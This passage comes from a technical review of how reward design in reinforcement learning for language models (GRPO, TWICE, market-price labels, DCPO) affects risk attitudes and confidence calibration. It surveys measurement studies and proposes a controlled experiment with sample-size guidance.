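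An earlier method, VinePPO, instead samples several new endings from both the start and the end of each turn, and credits the turn with the change in their average score. The credit therefore doesn't depend on how the original episode happened to end, but a precise estimate needs many samples. With two endings from each position and a success rate near 50%, the estimated change has a typical error of 50 percentage points. Reducing that error to 10 percentage points would take 50 endings from each position.

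Surio and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search tool. They checked the credit for 1,036 decisions in the 3-billion-parameter model against an estimate based on 128 rollouts per decision. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets. The wrong-sign column counts only decisions whose true effect was at least 5 points.

| Method | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Credit with the wrong sign | Tokens per update, relative to GRPO |
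|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 31.8% | 1.0 |
| One independent alternative ending | 40.3% | 44.3% | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 44.8% | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 1.7 |

TWICE beat GRPO by 5.3 and 4.5 points, but only part of this gain came from shared luck. When Surio and colleagues made the endings independent and kept the rest of the method, the smaller model still reached 41.2%, so sharing luck added about 1.5 points. Most of the remaining gain came from giving each turn its own credit. Doubling the number of GRPO rollouts added only 0.7 points, because each decision was still credited with the result of its whole episode.

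The method works best if the tools are deterministic, like a search engine over a fixed set of documents or a program in a sandbox. A live website may return something different the second time, unless the trainer has stored its first response. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, $\rho$ fell to 0.36, and the credit became noisier but was still right on average.

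TWICE does not average over chance events in the world. For example, a trading agent tested on stored prices would face the same price history in both versions of an episode. Comparing the two versions would show which decision was better on that history, but a trainer would need many histories to learn which is better in general.

### Market prices as labels

A real election or product launch happens once, so the trainer can't repeat it or change its schedule. The trainer can instead replace the outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as one from a prediction market. If a share that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 65 cents, the implied probability is about 65%.

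Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, recommend training on market prices when the data contain few similar events and on outcomes when they contain many. For an event with a 70% chance, a single outcome misses the true probability by 46 percentage points (root mean square), while a market price of 60% misses it by 10. The average outcome of 21 similar events also has a typical error of 10 points. With more than 21 events, outcomes are therefore more accurate than prices if traders make the same error every time. If traders' errors are independent and average zero, averaging reduces them at the same rate as the noise in outcomes, so prices remain more accurate.

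Under a proper scoring rule, a model trained only on market prices scores best by predicting the expected price. It therefore learns the market's errors along with the market's information, and Lee and colleagues warn that such a model will struggle to beat the market. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes training on prices as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, and lists thin trading and herding among the sources of that bias.

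A trainer can also use a label that averages the market price and the outcome. Suppose the price is 60% and the true probability is 70%. A label halfway between the price and the outcome cuts the noise by half, from 46 points to 23, but the best report becomes 65%, so half of the market's error remains. Lee and colleagues also mention giving the model the price as an input. If the reward still depends on the outcome, the model can learn when to depart from the price, and the label adds no bias.

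Lee and colleagues also suggest using a *later* market price as the label for an earlier forecast. Suppose a rocket launch has a 70% chance of success, and an engine test next month will either raise this to 100% or lower it to 40%, with equal probability. If the market is accurate after the test, its price will be either 100% or 40%. These average 70%, and each is 30 points away from it. This label is less noisy than the final outcome, and it works even if traders didn't know the odds of the test in advance. Trainers can also use it for questions that are still open.

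Levy (2025), in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, simulated noisy labels using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage probability. One version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the correct number. A second trained on a single random draw for each problem, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. A third earned rewards only for using the right format. The first got about 75% of the answers right, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. Training on single outcomes thus appeared to be worse than training with no information about the answers.

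This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because Levy's GRPO divided by the spread of the group's rewards. With single outcomes, that division pushes the answers to the extremes. With the correct number as the label, the median and the mean coincide, so the division doesn't shift the target. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and says this weakens the results for training on outcomes.

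Levy then trained on the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, with a short news summary for each. The score was the negative cross-entropy, which is the expected log score if the market price is the true probability, so closer to zero is better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. Because this score measures agreement with the market, it doesn't show that the trained model predicted outcomes better than Claude, and it can't show that the model beat the market.

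When Levy trained models on real outcomes, with older Wikipedia pages for information, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Dividing by the spread can't fully explain that failure, since it would normally push forecasts towards the extremes. The questions, information and tools also differed from those in the price experiment, so the two experiments don't show which label is better. Outcome labels can work, though. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasting models on them without the division, and both accuracy and calibration improved.

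### Group accuracy as the confidence target

The trainer can estimate a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem from the model's attempts at it. If six of eight attempts are correct, the estimate is 75%. Ma and colleagues use this estimate in *Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization* (DCPO).

The model states its confidence after its answer, and each part has its own reward, as described earlier. The target for rollout $i$'s confidence is

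$$t_i=\tfrac12\,\bar r+\tfrac12\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the share of correct answers in the group. With six correct answers out of eight, the target is 87.5% for a correct answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. The confidence reward is the negative absolute distance from this target.

Ma and colleagues' proof that the method produces honest confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but their reward uses absolute error. In this example, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by always stating 87.5%, the more common target, although it is right only 75% of the time. The mixed target reduces the overstatement that absolute error causes with single outcomes, but doesn't eliminate it. A model that always recognises a wrong answer would do best by giving it 37.5% instead of 0%.

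The practical results were good all the same. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of mathematics problems, using written confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target is the answer's own result | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, target is the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
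| Mixed target, without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separating the two rewards did much more than group averaging to reduce ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Without group averaging, ECE still fell to 0.138. Group averaging seems to have helped mostly with accuracy, which was about two points higher with it, and with the stability of the updates.

When group accuracy is the only target, right and wrong answers to the same problem get the same target, so training doesn't teach the model to tell them apart. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the model trained this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433, compared with 0.141 for the model trained on each answer's own result. Perhaps the model can notice that an attempt has gone wrong more easily than it can judge how hard an unfamiliar problem is.

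Group accuracy averages out randomness in the model's attempts, but not randomness in the event being predicted. That is enough in mathematics, where the answer is fixed. But suppose eight rollouts all predict that a drug trial with a 70% chance of success will succeed. The group's accuracy is 100% if the trial succeeds and 0% if it fails. All eight predictions are scored against the same outcome, so their average score is as noisy as any one of them.

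The trainer needs outcomes from other trials to average out randomness in the world. Xu and colleagues mention rewards based on how often an event occurred in similar situations. With 100 independent trials that each had a 70% chance, the observed rate would have a typical error of under 5 percentage points. But if half of those trials really had a 90% chance and half had a 50% chance, a model trained on the common rate would learn to predict 70% for all of them.

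## Testing a trained model for risk-seeking and overconfidence

The mechanisms above predict which training set-ups should distort a model, but finding out whether a real model has become risk-seeking requires measurement. Most published measurements compare models that differ in several kinds of training at once.

### Risk attitudes before and after post-training

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a 13-question risk-tolerance test from personal finance, where a higher score means more appetite for risk. They also had each model choose between lotteries and checked how often the best-fitting utility function predicted its choices.

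| Model | Plain prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |

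With the plain prompt, every model fell in the test's "average" band. The instruction-tuned versions scored two to four points lower than the pretrained ones, but the larger change was that they followed a cautious or aggressive prompt much more closely.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of outcome rewards. The instruct versions combine instruction tuning with preference and safety training, and the DeepSeek model learned by imitating a stronger reasoning model.

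The test can also make a model look more risk-seeking when it has only learned to maximise its average winnings. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option gets the highest risk score, but it also has the highest average payoff, $5,000.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with stated expected returns and standard deviations, answering with a single letter. All twelve were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. By the fitted formulas, Qwen3-8B would value a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation about as much as a sure 7% return, and Ministral 3 about as much as a sure 1.3% loss. All twelve models had already been through post-training, and the study didn't include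 pretrained versions, so it can't show which stage made them cautious.

The largest before-and-after comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models predict the answers of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Instruction-tuned models predicted them slightly worse than their pretrained counterparts, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models did worse by 0.14. The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. A model can become less human-like by becoming more cautious, less cautious or better at arithmetic, so these results don't show whether the models became more or less risk-seeking. They also don't separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of the rest of post-training.

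*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of outcome rewards. Its 20 models include versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage, RLVR. The models chose between gambles, given either the odds or a list of past payoffs in the prompt. The table gives a fitted measure of risk attitude for gains, where 1 is risk-neutral and higher values are risk-seeking.

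| Model and presentation | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, odds | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7B Think, odds | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 32B Think, odds | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 7B Instruct, past payoffs | 2.40 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 7B Think, past payoffs | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 32B Think, past payoffs | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

RLVR had no consistent effect. The Think models' apparently risk-seeking value of 1.33 comes from only three pairs of gambles, each also presented as losses. In every pair, the fitted formula predicts the same choice a risk-neutral agent would make. No pair has equal means, the case in which a preference for variance would be easiest to detect. RLVR also mostly rewards answers that match a fixed key, so these results are weak evidence about training on lucky outcomes.

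### Models in gambling tasks

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine that loses 10% of each bet on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. With a fixed bet of $10, they went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5–72% of games.

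Bankruptcy is a poor measure of risk-seeking, because any player who stays long enough in a losing game will probably go broke. In a follow-up test, Llama-3.1-8B chose one bet at the start and kept it, and it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could change its bet every round, it played for about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. It went bankrupt more often because it kept playing as well as because it bet more after losses.

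A second task in the same study gives better evidence about risk-seeking. The models could leave or take one of three losing gambles, and the gambles with the highest and lowest variance had the same expected loss. When the prompt told the models to set their own profit goal, the share choosing the highest-variance gamble rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. A prompt can make a model choose high-variance gambles more often without further training. Lee and colleagues did not compare models before and after training, so their results don't show where the tendency comes from.

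### The closest existing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on gambles with noisy rewards and then tested its attitude to risk on unrelated tasks. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it studies exploration. It trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on games with five options whose average payoffs were unknown. In each round, the model saw how often it had tried each option and the average payoff so far, then chose again.

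One version of the model received the noisy payoff as its reward. Another received a noise-free reward based on the true average value of the option it chose. A third was rewarded for copying the choices of a standard exploration algorithm. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 games of 300 rounds. The last column is the share of games in which the model never chose the best option after round 150.

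| Training reward | Average payoff | Best option chosen | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Noisy payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Noise-free value | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Copying the algorithm | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

Training raised the average payoff, but the trained models sometimes gave up on the best option after poor early results, as in the hot stove effect. Noise in the reward doesn't seem to be the cause, since this also happened with noise-free rewards. The difference between 4.7% and 6.2% is only one game (three versus four).

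When Chen and colleagues tested the models on games with win-or-lose payoffs, both kept much of their skill, though their worst results varied more than those of the model trained to copy the algorithm. The experiment can't show risk-seeking, because all the options in the training games had the same variance. The noise-free reward was also rescaled within each game, so the two versions differed in more than noise. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes similar training of Gemma 2 models at three levels of noise, but it is also about exploration.

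### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A clean test would compare training runs that differ in only one part of the reward calculation. This takes eight sets of runs, all starting from the same model and using the same prompts, group size and number of updates. The sets cover every combination of three settings: whether the trainer scores each choice on one outcome or the average of 16, whether the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within the group, and whether the reward is the score itself or a pass/fail mark. Runs that don't divide by the spread should divide by a fixed number instead, so that the typical update is the same size in every run.

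The training task is to choose between a sure payment and a gamble with stated odds, presented as everyday business decisions. The sure payment should sometimes be above the gamble's mean and sometimes below it, so that there is something to learn. Choices with equal means then show what each reward does to the attitude to risk. Take a sure payment of 10 and three gambles, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6:

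- Symmetric: 16 or 4 with equal probability.
- Rare disaster: 12 with probability 90%, otherwise −8.
- Rare jackpot: 8 with probability 90%, otherwise 28.

The table gives each gamble's expected advantage in a group of eight rollouts, four of which take the gamble with independent outcomes. The trainer averages outcomes before applying the pass mark of 12. A positive number means training favours gambling.

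| Reward | Outcomes | Divides by spread | Symmetric | Rare disaster | Rare jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 16 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | Yes | 0 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| Score | 16 | Yes | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Pass mark | 1 | No | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Pass mark | 16 | No | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Pass mark | 1 | Yes | +0.57 | +0.91 | +0.14 |
| Pass mark | 16 | Yes | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 |

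The division alone makes the model accept rare disasters and refuse rare jackpots, while this pass mark makes it accept all three gambles. If models with neither became risk-seeking when trained on single outcomes but not on averages, the noise itself would have an effect that the theory of the average update doesn't predict.

A parallel set of eight runs should train a model to forecast simulated events, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The pass/fail version could reward only forecasts within 20 percentage points of the outcome, which counts as 0% or 100%. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% would never pass, but any forecast of at least 80% would pass 70% of the time.

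All the models should then take the same tests, whichever task they trained on:

- New lotteries with equal means but different variances and skews. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two ways of asking, which are to have the model choose between two gambles and to ask for the most it would pay to play one.
- Unrelated decisions under uncertainty. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses three open-ended tasks, including flying a drone in uncertain wind, to check whether a model's attitude carries over between domains.
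- Forecasts of real events that nobody could have known about when the model was trained.

The tests should also change the format. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models towards a chosen degree of risk aversion. They then hid the decision inside a longer task, had the model act through a tool, replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely", or let it divide a budget however it chose. On these tests, Qwen models trained on multiple-choice gambles made the intended choice only 46–57% of the time, compared with 90% and 95% for Qwen models trained on a written description of a cautious character.

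When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options, the models trained on multiple-choice gambles often answered in their old format and put the whole budget on the gamble. An evaluator could easily mistake this for risk-seeking.

The experiment also needs a model with a known attitude to risk, to check that the tests would detect it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B towards a risk-aversion value of 0.0045, then measured 0.00456 on portfolio choices the model hadn't trained on.

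### How many questions and training runs

Suppose a model says it is 80% sure, and the evaluator wants to know whether it is really right only 70% of the time. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of questions needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx137.$$

| True accuracy when the model says 80% | Questions needed |
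|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |
| 78% | about 3,200 |

To detect a ten-point gap between a model's stated confidence of about 80% and its accuracy, an evaluator needs 137 questions that the model answers with that confidence. If only a tenth of its answers carry that confidence, the evaluator needs 1,370 questions in total. Telling apart two models that are right 70% and 80% of the time takes about 294 questions for each.

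The questions must also have independent outcomes. The outcomes of ten questions about one election depend largely on the same chance events. If questions come in groups of ten and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions required rises 3.7-fold, from 137 to about 507. Asking the model the same question many times gives a better estimate of its usual answer but adds no new outcomes.

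For lotteries with equal means, an evaluator needs about 390 different choices per model to distinguish a model that gambles 50% of the time from one that gambles 60%. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,570 per model.

Thousands of choices from one training run can't show what a training method does in general, because runs of the same method differ by chance. If the share of choices that are gambles varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two methods takes about six runs of each, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 17. Six runs for each of the eight reward designs would make 48 runs for the gambling task alone, which is feasible with a small model.

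### Mistakes in reading the results

*ECE can fall while a model becomes more confident.* If a model states 95% confidence on every answer and is right half the time, its ECE is 0.45. If training raises its confidence to 97% and its accuracy to 75%, ECE falls to 0.22. Its answers are more reliable, but it is no better at expressing doubt. To separate the change in confidence from the change in accuracy, an evaluator can take the questions the model gets wrong both before and after training and compare its confidence on them. Comparing all the wrong answers from before training with all those from after would be less fair, because the trained model's remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions.

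*A small test inflates ECE.* Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel across bins. With forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 200 forecasts and about 0.02 on 2,000. An evaluator should simulate the ECE of a perfect forecaster on the same test and report it next to the model's. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is the same at any test size.

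*A model may not act on what it writes.* *LLMs are Greedy Agents* lists a "knowing-doing gap" among the common failures of models in these games. To test for this gap, an evaluator can take a model that claims 90% confidence in an answer and offer it a choice between $10 if the answer is right and a ticket with a 75% chance of $10. A model that picks the ticket is not acting on its stated confidence. Both options pay either $10 or nothing, so the model's attitude to risk should not affect the choice. The evaluator should ask for the confidence and offer the choice in separate conversations, since a model that has just written "90%" may bet on its answer only to be consistent.

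*Rewording the prompt can change the measured attitude to risk.* Buchanan and Foster worded the same portfolio choices in three ways. With the original wording, the formula fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's choices equates a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation to a sure return of 0.9%. With a compact table, the equivalent sure return is 9.9%, which is almost risk-neutral. Presenting past payoffs instead of odds can matter as much. This change raised Ge and colleagues' risk measure for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.93 to 1.57, though their formula fitted the model's choices poorly when it saw past payoffs.

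The order of the options matters most when they are about equally good. In Buchanan and Foster's study, position alone decided 42% of the open models' choices between portfolios designed to be equally attractive, but none of their choices when one portfolio was clearly better. Order is especially likely to affect choices between lotteries with equal means, because a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option. Each lottery should therefore appear in both orders. Asking the model to reason first doesn't reliably reduce the effect. For equally good options, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the first option from the equivalent of choosing it 54% of the time to 93%.

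*A bad gamble can still pay off.* In the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 40%, a model that always gambles will beat one that never does in 40% of single trials, 17% of ten-trial tests and just under 2% of 100-trial tests. When the odds are known, the evaluator can score each choice by its expected value without running the gamble. For real trades the odds are unknown, so a fair test needs many independent outcomes. The evaluator should also record the size and variance of each bet before its outcome is known.
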